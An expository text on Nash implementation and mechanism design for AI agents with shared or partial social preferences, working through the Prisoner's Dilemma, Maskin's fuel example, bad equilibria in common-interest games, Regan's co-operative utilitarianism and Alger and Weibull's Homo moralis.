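# Nash implementation and mechanism design for AI agents with social preferences

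## Games, social orderings and what it means to implement a rule

Implementation theory is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to design rules under which the members of a group, each choosing for itself, reach a given goal for the group. Economists built the theory for citizens, bidders and firms, whose wishes they took as given. Developers of AI agents can also influence what their agents want through training, so they also need to know whether a group will reach the best outcome if every agent in it is trained to value the same ranking of outcomes.

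Each agent controls only its own choice, but the outcome depends on every agent's choice. We need a few terms to identify when this causes problems.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the choices open to each, and a numerical payoff for each agent at every combination of choices. A higher payoff means the agent likes the result better. Calling something an agent does not imply that it has an inner life. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the word for anything usefully described as pursuing goals, including people, firms, governments and software.

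An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. In some equilibria, though, every agent would gain if they all changed their choices together.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for testifying against the other. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both confess than when both stay silent. Historians usually credit Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who ran an experiment with the game in 1950; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make the idea easier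 for an audience of psychologists. With the two moves renamed "cooperate" and "defect", and agent A's payoff written first, the running example looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both agents are selfish, meaning each maximises its own payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's best response either way, so it is a dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium. It is the only one, because in every other cell at least one agent is cooperating and would gain by defecting. Letting the agents randomise adds no equilibria, because defection also beats cooperation against any mixture of the two. Selfish agents therefore get 1 each, although they would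 get 3 each if both cooperated.

The argument requires only that the lone defector's payoff exceeds the payoff from mutual cooperation, which exceeds the payoff from mutual defection, which exceeds the lone cooperator's. The players don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense, because the payoffs can represent any goals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For example, two agents devoted to different charities can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

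### Ranking outcomes for the group

Calling 3 each "better" than 1 each for the pair requires a social ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse for the group. Every reasonable ordering agrees here, since both agents prefer 3 each. Other comparisons require choosing a measure. One option is the sum of the payoffs, called the utilitarian measure. Another is the lowest payoff, called the Rawlsian or maximin measure. A third is the product of the payoffs, which rewards both a high total and an even split. "Social welfare", or W, will mean the sum unless the text names another measure.

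| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum (W) | Lowest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One defects alone | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three measures rank mutual cooperation first. The sum ranks a lone defection second, nearly as good as mutual cooperation, while the other two rank it worst. This disagreement over second place becomes important once the agents themselves hold these orderings.

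The agreement about first place depends partly on the payoffs chosen. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a lone defection now totals 7 against 6 for mutual cooperation, so the sum ranks it higher. Some writers exclude such cases by definition, requiring mutual cooperation to pay each agent at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. The table above meets this condition (3 against 2.5). Adding payoffs across agents also requires measuring them on a common scale, whereas finding the best responses in the equilibrium argument only required knowing which of an agent's own payoffs was larger.

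People disagree about which social ordering a group should use. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 result that no general method, except making one member a dictator, turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking.

### States, social choice rules and mechanisms

Anyone who reads the payoff table can see which outcome has the highest sum. Designers of rules usually know less than that. In the Nobel lecture on the subject, Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, works through a small case in which an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings depend on how much weight they put on the future, and there are two possibilities:

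| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** (the present matters more) | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| **State 2** (the future matters more) | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

A state is the set of facts that fixes everyone's preferences. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority doesn't. The authority would like a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. This list of the desirable outcome or outcomes for each state is a social choice rule. If the authority knew the state, it could order the right fuel. Instead, it has to get the information from Alice and Bob, who care about their own rankings and not the authority's.

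The authority could ask each consumer to report the state, follow the reports when they match, and toss a coin between oil and gas when they don't. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always reports state 1. Their reports never match, so the authority always tosses the coin and gets the right fuel half the time.

A mechanism is the rules of a game: what each agent may do or say, and which outcome follows. The coin-toss procedure is a mechanism, just a poor one. Maskin's better one gives Alice a choice of Top or Bottom and Bob a choice of Left or Right:

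| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice prefers oil to nuclear, so she responds with Top, and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, because she now prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal. Bob prefers gas to nuclear, so he responds with Right, and the outcome is gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which produces the fuel the rule selects for that state, even though the authority designed the game without knowing the state.

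A mechanism becomes a game with equilibria only when a state supplies the preferences. The same grid of fuels is a different game in state 1 than in state 2, so fixed rules can produce different outcomes as the facts change.

### Full and partial implementation

Alice and Bob's grid has only one equilibrium, but many mechanisms have more than one. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, give a simple example in which three or more agents all know the state. The designer asks each of them to report it, follows the consensus, and disregards a single dissenter. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, since no agent can change the outcome by deviating alone. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to report the same false state, even if they would all prefer the outcome of honest reporting.

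Write F(θ) for the set of desirable outcomes in state θ, and NE(θ) for the set of outcomes that a mechanism's Nash equilibria produce in that state. Then:

- **Full implementation:** NE(θ) = F(θ) in every state. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desirable ones.
- **Partial implementation:** in every state at least one outcome in NE(θ) is also in F(θ). Other equilibrium outcomes may be anything.

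A bad equilibrium is one whose outcome the social choice rule does not select. Full implementation rules out bad equilibria, while partial implementation allows them. Under weak implementation, an intermediate notion, the rule selects every equilibrium outcome, but some outcomes it selects may never arise. Maskin and Sjostrom treat this as a case of full implementation, since a mechanism that weakly implements a rule fully implements a narrower version of it.

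The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the difference between partial and full implementation matters. Suppose two agents play it with a 90 per cent chance after each round that another follows, so that they expect to play ten rounds. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. An agent that sticks to this strategy expects to earn 30, while one that defects at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an expected total of 14. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, as John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's work. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that tries cooperating against a partner committed to defection gets 0 instead of 1 for that round and changes nothing afterwards. The two agents' combined expected payoff is 60 in the cooperative equilibrium and 20 in the defecting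 one. If the goal is mutual cooperation in every round, repetition implements it partially but not fully.

A designer could reasonably score the mechanism at either 60 or 20. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian tradition of control theory that uses a separate index for each approach. One index is the value at the equilibrium best for the designer. It relies on a "benevolence hypothesis", that agents who are indifferent between actions will pick the one the designer prefers. The other index is the value at the worst equilibrium, which gives a guaranteed result. Partial implementation corresponds to the first index, and full implementation, which places a demand on all equilibria, corresponds to the second.

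Optimism is reasonable if somebody can pick the equilibrium, as a developer who trains every agent in a system could. Agents from different developers that meet for the first time have nobody to do this for them. Maskin and Sjostrom add that a planner cannot assume whatever theory of behaviour suits the plan, because in experiments people's behaviour depends even on supposedly irrelevant features such as the labels on the strategies. Bad equilibria also occur in practical institutions. The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* gives the example of conventional double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers submit prices. These tend to have many equilibria, including some in which hardly anyone trades.

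### Origins of the theory

The field grew out of an argument about central planning. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planned economy could do as well as a market one, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. By Maskin's account, Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that both sides left terms such as "decentralization" undefined. He supplied definitions in papers from 1960 and 1972. He defined a mechanism broadly enough to cover almost any way of making a group decision, so one could start with a goal and look for an institution that achieves it. He also introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that agents find it in their own interest to reveal what they know.

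During the 1970s several economists formulated the revelation principle. Roughly, whatever a mechanism achieves in one of its equilibria, a designer can also achieve by asking agents for their private information under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. This greatly simplified the search for mechanisms, but it did not address what other equilibria those rules might have. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) wrote a background paper for the economics prize that Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared. The paper identifies the danger that participants end up in an inferior equilibrium, and credits Maskin with the first general solution.

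Maskin circulated that solution as a working paper in 1977 and published it in a journal in 1999. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) requires full implementation, meaning that every desirable outcome can arise as a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium leads to a desirable outcome. The main theorem shows that a suitable mechanism exists if there are at least three agents and the rule satisfies monotonicity and no veto power.

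### Why the question arises for AI agents

Most work on AI alignment concerns one system and the people it answers to. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on third parties. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Their example is a recommendation system that increases engagement on a social network, as its operator intended, but also increases political polarisation. If the operator learns this and carries on, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

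The distinction becomes sharper when the affected party also has an agent. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to negotiate service agreements, allocate shared resources and maintain common codebases with little human oversight. If two directly aligned agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with its own operator's interests as its payoff, both defect. Each agent has served its operator as well as it could given the other's choice, yet both operators get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both agents cooperated. Stopping at direct alignment can therefore harm the operators themselves as well as bystanders.

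Korinek and Balwit also consider an ideal case, in which the social alignment problem would be solved because whoever sets a system's goals is perfectly altruistic and reads society's preferences correctly. That is plausible for a single system acting on a passive world. With several systems, good goals are not enough, because even agents with identical and impeccable goals have to coordinate on the same equilibrium, and they may settle on a poor one that no agent can improve on by changing only its own strategy.

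A designer can change the outcome a group of agents reaches by changing either the rules or the agents' preferences. In the running example, fining every defector 3 leaves a lone defector with 2 and mutual defectors with −2 each. Cooperating is then better against both a cooperator (3 rather than 2) and a defector (0 rather than −2), so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, provided somebody can observe defections and collect the fines. Changing preferences means leaving the moves and their consequences as they are and training each agent to maximise something other than its own payoff, such as W.

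Researchers disagree about whether to focus on agents' goals or on the rules they play under. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone will not be enough, because no contract can distinguish between all the situations that may arise, and that developers should therefore build agents that give weight to others' welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues instead that in an open ecosystem, nobody can assume that all agents have received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will survive stronger optimisation. The project it describes, *CoopEval* (2026), leaves the agents' goals alone and adds mechanisms to existing one-shot dilemmas. This is a narrower task than the energy authority's, which could design its game from scratch.

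The Foundation's doubt is serious for deployed systems, where some agents will be selfish. We set it aside for now and assume that every agent sincerely holds the same social ordering, which is the most favourable test of the preference lever. If a bad equilibrium survives under this assumption, selfishness cannot be the cause.

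## Equilibria when every agent holds the same social ordering

In a common-interest game, all agents rank the outcomes identically. Training every agent on the same social ordering turns any game into a common-interest game. Each combination of choices then has a single value, W or whatever measure the agents share, and every agent wants to maximize it, so no agent gains by exploiting another.

### The best outcome is always an equilibrium, but others can be too

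Any combination of choices that gives the highest possible W is a Nash equilibrium. W is every agent's payoff, so no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

The proof requires only that W has a maximum, which it always has when finitely many agents each have finitely many choices. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives the same argument for moral agents and extends it to groups. When all agents together produce the best possible result, no subgroup can improve on it, even if all its members change their choices at once.

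A shared ordering therefore achieves partial implementation. As long as the rules let the agents reach a best outcome, every state has an equilibrium that produces one, and the designer doesn't need to know the state. Partial implementation fails for selfish agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for them. Full implementation also requires that no equilibrium lead to a worse outcome, and a small example from Regan shows that a shared ordering cannot guarantee this.

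Two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. Both care only about how good the world is overall, which depends on the buttons as follows:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If Poof pushes, Whiff's best response is to push, for 10 rather than 0. If Poof holds back, Whiff's best response is to hold back, for 6 rather than 0. The same is true for Poof, so there is one equilibrium in which both push and another in which neither does. The second is a bad equilibrium, worth 4 less to both agents, but neither can reach the first alone. In a third equilibrium, each pushes with probability 3/8, which leaves the other indifferent between its two choices (3/8 × 10 = 5/8 × 6). The expected value is then 3.75, which is worse than if neither ever pushed.

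Larger groups can get stuck in the same way. Regan discusses a case from the philosopher Gerald Barnes in which a thousand people live under a dictator. If 500 of them revolt together, the dictator falls. If fewer revolt, they fail and the regime executes them all. When nobody revolts, each person is already doing the best thing available, because a lone rebel would be executed without bringing down the dictator.

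Overuse of a shared resource can also be a bad equilibrium, even among people who care only about the total benefit. Suppose a lawn dies once a certain number of people have walked across it. If everyone else is crossing, one more person does no further damage and saves a minute, so each person is right to cross. But they would all prefer that only those in the greatest hurry crossed and the lawn survived.

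### The Prisoner's Dilemma under several shared orderings

In the running example, where a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0, each shared ordering produces a different game. In the last row of the table, the lone defector gets 7 instead of 5.

| Shared ordering | Both cooperate | One defects alone | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 2 | both cooperate |
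| Lowest payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Product | 9 | 0 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Sum, lone defector gets 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | only A defects; only B defects |

When W is the sum of the two agents' payoffs, cooperating gives a higher W whether the other agent cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2). Cooperation is therefore a dominant strategy and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, so training both agents on W completely solves the problem.

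Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when both agents rank outcomes by the lowest payoff. If one agent switched to cooperating, it would get 0 and its partner 5, so the lowest payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium when both rank outcomes by the product of payoffs, because the same switch would reduce the product from 1 to 0. Each ordering also has an equilibrium in which the agents randomise. Each agent cooperates with probability 1/4 under the lowest payoff, for an expected value of 0.75, and with probability 1/10 under the product, for an expected value of 0.9. Both are lower than the value of 1 from both agents defecting for certain.

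The sum can produce a bad equilibrium, just as egalitarian measures can. Suppose the lone cooperator loses 4 instead of getting 0. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs now total 1 when only one agent defects and 2 when both do. An agent that cares only about the total will then answer defection with defection, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, as it is under the other two measures.

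When a lone defector gets 7 and the other agent gets 0, the agents instead have to settle which of them defects, because the total is highest when exactly one does. Neither minds being the one who gets 0, since each cares only about the total. But if both defect, the total is 2, and if neither defects because each expects the other to, it is 6.

Agents that cannot agree on which of them should defect may randomise. If each cooperates with probability p, the expected W is 6p + 7(1 − p) for an agent that cooperates and 7p + 2(1 − p) for one that defects. The two are equal at p = 5/6, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to cooperate with probability 5/6. Both then cooperate with probability 25/36, exactly one defects with probability 10/36, and both defect with probability 1/36. The expected W is about 6.17, slightly above the 6 from both always cooperating and well below the 7 from exactly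 one defecting.

### A condition that excludes bad equilibria

Bad equilibria cannot arise if each agent has an action that yields a higher W than any of its other actions, whatever the others do. Every agent will then take that action, so there is only one equilibrium. That equilibrium must be the best outcome, because a best outcome is always an equilibrium.

Regan uses a related argument to show that agents with one shared goal can never face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone's dominant strategy leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other. If the agents switch one at a time from any outcome to their dominant actions, no switch lowers W, so the final outcome is at least as good as the first. The argument fails for selfish agents because A's switch to defection raises A's payoff but lowers B's. Agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate, but never because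 they are tempted to defect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with agents that value the sum, the condition holds when the total from a lone defection lies between the totals from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The original game meets it because 5 lies between 2 and 6, but the condition fails if the total from a lone defection is 7 or 1. A developer who trains agents on W without knowing which of these payoffs the agents will face has not fully implemented the best outcome, because full implementation has to work in every state.

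The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two agents, it is enough for one to have such an action and the other to have a single best response to it. The condition suits tasks in which each agent's contribution helps regardless of what the others contribute. It fails when a contribution is worth making only if enough others make it too, as in the uprising against the dictator, and when one contribution makes another redundant.

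### The debate over act-utilitarianism

Philosophers studied this problem as a question about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. If W measures consequences, a right act is a best response in a common-interest game, so everyone in a group acts rightly if and only if the group is in a Nash equilibrium. Whether universal right action guarantees the best result therefore depends on whether a common-interest game can have bad equilibria.

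D. H. Hodgson argued in the 1960s that a society of perfect act-utilitarians would lose two of its most useful practices, truth-telling and promise-keeping. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out the argument, these practices let people exchange information and make fixed plans, but only if people expect others to be truthful and keep their word. A speaker who cares only about consequences has reason to tell the truth only if the hearer will believe it, and the hearer has reason to believe it only if the speaker has reason to tell the truth. Hodgson therefore thought that such expectations would never form. The handout points out that the argument, even if sound, shows only that people shouldn't live by act-utilitarianism, not that the theory is false. That distinction doesn't help someone deciding what goal to give a group of agents.

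Several philosophers replied that Hodgson's conclusion was too strong. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, David Lewis objected that Hodgson tacitly allowed the utilitarians no premises except those written into the example. Real people know much more about each other. J. L. Mackie used simple games to argue that act-utilitarians could cooperate and come close to ordinary truth-telling, though promises would play only a limited role among them. Allan Gibbard also tried to refute Hodgson in a Harvard dissertation on utilitarianism and coordination.

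In Regan's view, each camp had overstated what it had shown. The critics had shown that universal act-utilitarianism does not guarantee the best result, but they thought they had shown that it sometimes rules that result out. The defenders had shown that it never does, and mistook this for proof that it guarantees the best result. Guaranteeing the best result and merely allowing it correspond to full and partial implementation, a distinction Regan drew for moral theories without using the economists' terms.

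*Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward 2023) restates the problem as the "Altruist's Dilemma". Henry wants to do as much good as possible and asks an advisory group whether to campaign for political reform. The advisers agree that reform would do enormous good, but it needs more campaigners than there are, so they recommend earning money and giving it to charity. Henry then realises that many equally able friends have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, reform would probably have succeeded.

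The advisers only told each person what that person had most reason to do, which any of the friends could have worked out unaided, although Henry first blames them for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Everyone choosing charity and everyone choosing politics are both equilibria, and politics is the better one. Hayward concludes that the reasons it would be best for people to act on are not always reasons for each person to pick the best available act.

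### Coordination problems that selfish agents would not have

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) shows that altruism can create a coordination problem where selfish agents have none, so bad equilibria are not always left over from selfishness.

This can happen in an exam marked on a curve, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Two students can each study or relax. If both study, they learn a lot. If only one studies, that student comes top and the other fails.

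| | B studies | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A studies** | 3, 3 | 4, −1 |
| **A relaxes** | −1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A selfish student studies whatever the other does, because studying yields 3 rather than −1 if the other studies, and 4 rather than 2 if the other relaxes. Both therefore study, and the total payoff W is 6, the highest available. Now suppose both students care only about W, which is 6 if both study, 3 if one does and 4 if neither does. If B is relaxing, studying would raise A's payoff by 2 but lower B's by 3, so A relaxes too. Both relaxing is now an equilibrium, with a W of 4, and in it each student gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both were selfish.

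Changing agents' preferences can therefore make a set of rules perform worse. The rules of this game fully implement the best outcome when agents are selfish, but only partially implement it when agents care only about the total. A developer who changes agents' preferences would need to check the equilibria again, even if the rules worked well before.

### Choosing the obvious best, and talking it over

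An obvious response to the Whiff and Poof example, and roughly the one Mackie gave, is that sensible agents would both choose the combination with the highest value, as if they had agreed on it. They would do so because each knows that the other is rational and well informed and has the same social ordering.

Regan objects that pushing does not follow from the goal of making the world as good as possible, though he doesn't deny that sensible people would push. If Poof holds back for whatever reason, Whiff best serves that goal by holding back too. Likewise, training an agent to value W does not by itself teach it to expect that its partner will push.

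One attempt to supply it assumes that an agent with no information should treat its partner as equally likely to push or hold back. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and holding back 3, so both agents push. But this result depends on the particular numbers. Regan changes one of them, so that the world is worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes and still worth 0 when Poof alone does. Whiff then expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from holding back, so Whiff pushes, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from holding back, so Poof holds back. They end up with 5, when they could have had 10 by both pushing or 6 by both holding back.

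Another attempt appeals to symmetry. Since the two agents are in identical positions, whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and if they must act alike, they should push. Regan answers with a game worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The agents' positions are still symmetrical, but the best outcome requires them to act differently. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each agent should adopt the randomised strategy that would be best for all to adopt. Here, each agent would push with probability 4/5, for an expected value of 3.2, which is more than they get if both push but less than if exactly one does.

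The symmetry argument is stronger when the agents are exact copies. Two runs of the same deterministic program with the same input will make the same choice, so in the original game they can reach only 10 or 6, and a program that takes this into account will push. In the game with values 3, 4 and 0, being copies is a disadvantage because the agents cannot take different roles unless something distinguishes them, such as a serial number or a random draw. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma where the best outcome is that exactly one agent defects.

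Letting the agents talk beforehand, though seemingly an easier fix, does not always work. They may have no chance to talk, or the gain may not be worth the trouble. Regan argues that even effortless conversation does not guarantee that they will keep an agreement. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push. Whiff should push if Poof is going to push, and hold back otherwise. Both keeping the agreement and both breaking it are equilibria, because the conversation has not changed any of the values in the table.

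The statement might still have changed what the agents expect of each other. Peter Singer argued that a hearer with no reason to trust or distrust a statement is at least as likely to think it true as false, and that even a slight tilt towards belief would build on itself until both parties had adequate reason to keep their word. Regan replies that the hearer can simply ignore the statement. He discusses Mackie's example of two act-utilitarians about to collide on a pavement, one of whom calls out "Go to your left!" Regan agrees that the other would step left in our world, where people already use such words to communicate. In a world without that practice, he argues, the hearer would sensibly conclude that the speaker was exercising his voice.

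If hardly anyone else keeps agreements, a utilitarian cannot build up the practice by keeping one, because that changes nobody's expectations. The practice therefore has a good and a bad equilibrium of its own. Regan says only that a shared goal doesn't ensure that act-utilitarians can make use of agreements, whereas Hodgson held that they could not use them at all. For agents that already share a language and usually do what they say, an agreement to push will probably be enough. It works partly because these agents are in the habit of keeping their word, so a developer who relies on it has to make sure that every agent has this habit and expects it of the rest.

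### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

Regan wanted a moral theory that would be "adaptable", meaning that the agents who comply with it, however many there are, together produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. Act-utilitarianism meets this standard for a single agent but not for Whiff and Poof as a pair. The rule "do your part in the plan that would be best if everyone followed it" works when everyone complies. But if Poof is never going to push, Whiff still pushes under this rule, and the result is 0.

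Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which acts to perform. The button game shows why. Suppose the theory always leaves each agent some way to comply. When Poof holds back, the theory must require Whiff to hold back too, since pushing would produce 0 instead of 6. By the same reasoning, it must require Poof to hold back when Whiff does. So if neither pushes, both comply, but together they get 6 when they could have had 10.

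The way out is to require a way of deciding as well as an act. Under what Regan calls co-operative utilitarianism, each agent goes through five steps:

1. It holds itself ready to do its part in a joint effort to produce the best results.
2. It works out which other agents are also willing, understand the situation, and correctly identify their fellow co-operators.
3. It works out what the remaining agents will do, or how they would respond.
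4. It finds the best joint plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour.
5. It does its part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow the procedure, each recognises the other as a co-operator. Their best joint plan is to push, so they both push and get 10. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff finds nobody to co-operate with and holds back, and they get 6. In both cases, the agents following the procedure achieve the best result they could have.

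The second step is essential because if Whiff and Poof are both willing but each takes the other for a non-co-operator, both hold back and they are in the bad equilibrium again. Recognition is also harder than checking that the other agent has the right goal, since it involves what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. Regan argues that co-operators need some minimum of correct beliefs about each other's motives and understanding, and no false beliefs at the higher levels. They don't need the whole infinite series, in which Whiff knows that Poof is willing and well informed, knows that Poof knows the same about Whiff, and so on. Regan also constructs a formal version of the procedure that takes each agent a finite number of steps and in which the agents who follow it correctly always identify one another.

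Even this version does not specify when a group should stop checking and act. If several plans are equally good, as when one of two agents must defect, the co-operators also need to compare tentative plans until they match. Regan admits that hardly anyone could carry out the full procedure in practice and offers a simpler one, which amounts to common sense for Whiff and Poof. An agent estimates who is willing to co-operate, forms a view of what the rest will do, and does its part in the plan that seems best.

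Using the procedure can also have bad consequences of its own, which the definition of adaptability leaves out. Thinking takes time, and the gain from coordinating may be too small to justify it. Regan also imagines a mad telepath who will bomb a department store if they catch Whiff using the procedure. In that case, the group would do better if Whiff followed some other theory.

In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) approaches the recognition problem by asking what an agent can control. A driver stuck behind a slow truck can get to work on time without crashing only by accelerating and changing lanes together. Doing both is worth 0, doing neither −5, and doing just one causes a crash worth −10. This has the same structure as the button game, with the driver's foot and hands in place of Whiff and Poof. It would be silly for the driver to predict what the hands will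 do and then choose the best response for the foot, because one intention controls both.

An agent usually cannot control other people's actions as it controls its own. Portmore describes a button game between a co-operator and a non-co-operator, in which the co-operator would be wrong to count on the other's help. He argues that an agent should rely on another's contribution only if it can ensure that contribution, for instance by having the right attitudes, and should otherwise treat the other's behaviour as outside its control. This condition is stricter than Mackie's, which allows an agent to rely on a rational partner. It also suggests why a single developer running every agent has an advantage, since a central plan can control Whiff and Poof much as a driver's intention controls the driver's foot and hands.

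### Agents that ask what would happen if everyone acted alike

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study agents that avoid the recognition problem by giving weight to a hypothetical question. Such an agent, which they call *Homo moralis*, considers the payoff it would get if the others acted as it does, alongside the payoff it will actually get. With two agents, its utility from choosing x when the other chooses y is

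u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff from choosing x against y, and κ, a number from 0 to 1, is its moral weight. When κ = 0, the agent maximises its payoff, and when κ = 1, it considers only what would happen if both agents acted alike.

In Whiff and Poof, π is the value of the world. If neither agent pushes, the actual and hypothetical results are both 6, so Whiff's utility is 6. If only Whiff pushes, the actual result is 0 but the hypothetical one is 10, so Whiff's utility is (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 10 = 10κ. So when Poof doesn't push, Whiff pushes if κ exceeds 0.6. Above that level, pushing is better whatever Poof does, and if both agents have a κ above 0.6, the bad equilibrium disappears.

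Alger and Weibull derive the result for any number of agents. Each agent chooses one of two norms and earns a for every other agent that shares the better norm, or b for every other agent that shares the worse one. Everyone following the worse norm is an equilibrium if and only if κ is at most b/a, which is 0.6 when a = 10 and b = 6. It remains an equilibrium however altruistic the agents are, because an altruist that switches alone earns nothing and deprives the others of a partner.

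The same formula applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with π as each agent's own payoff. Alger and Weibull find that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once κ reaches (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, if agents can only cooperate or defect outright. If they can also randomise, they have more ways to deviate, and the required κ rises to 2/3.

These agents don't need to identify anyone. A Whiff with a moral weight of 0.7 pushes without knowing anything about Poof, so it can't go wrong through false beliefs about Poof's beliefs. But Whiff also pushes when Poof is certain not to, and gets 0, whereas Regan's co-operator would not push and would get 6.

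A lone moral agent can do more damage in a larger group. In a group of four, suppose each agent earns 10 per matching partner under the better norm and 6 under the worse. If all four follow the worse norm, each earns 18 and W is 72. If one agent has a moral weight above 0.6 and the other three are selfish, the moral agent switches to the better norm and earns nothing. The other three stay, because two partners at 6 are worth more than one at 10, and each now earns 12. W falls to 36, although it would be 120 if all four switched. Having more moral agents can lead to a better outcome. In a large population with these payoffs, once more than 37.5 per cent of the others have switched, even a selfish agent earns more by switching.

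Universalising also has trouble when the best outcome requires different roles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 7, an agent with κ = 1 asks which strategy would be best if both agents used it. The answer is to cooperate with probability 5/6, which gives a pair of such agents an expected W of about 6.17. An expected W of 7 would require one agent to cooperate and the other to defect, but universalising assumes that both use the same strategy.

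## Agents that weigh the social ordering against their own payoff

Training may well leave an agent between selfishness and complete devotion to the group, so that it cares about W but cares more about its own payoff. The simplest model of such an agent adds the two:

utility = own payoff + λW

The social weight λ is 0 for a selfish agent and grows with the agent's concern for the group. Researchers can estimate it from a language model's choices, as a later section describes. Many papers use another form:

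utility = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × W

In this form α runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that cares only about W. When α < 1, dividing by 1 − α leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged and gives the first form, with λ = α/(1 − α). No finite λ corresponds to α = 1. Because W includes the agent's own payoff, the agent gives its own payoff full weight and everyone else's weight α. For example, an agent with λ = 1 has α = 1/2, so it gives other agents' payoffs half the weight of its own.

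Apt and Schäfer (2011) show in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* how to convert between these two scales and two others. In a two-agent game, an agent with λ = 2 has an altruism level of 2/3, 4/5 or 2/5, depending on which of the other scales a paper uses, so a figure such as "altruism of 0.5" means little without its formula.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma at each level of concern

Suppose both agents in the running example have the same λ. A's utility is then:

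| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + 6λ | 5λ |
| **A defects** | 5 + 5λ | 1 + 2λ |

If B cooperates, defecting earns A 2 more but lowers W by 1, so A defects when λ is below 2. If B defects, cooperating costs A 1 but raises W by 3, so A cooperates when λ is above 1/3. This gives three ranges:

| λ | α | Equilibria without randomising | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | below 1/4 | both defect | 2 |
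| between 1/3 and 2 | between 1/4 and 2/3 | only A defects; only B defects | 5 |
| above 2 | above 2/3 | both cooperate | 6 |

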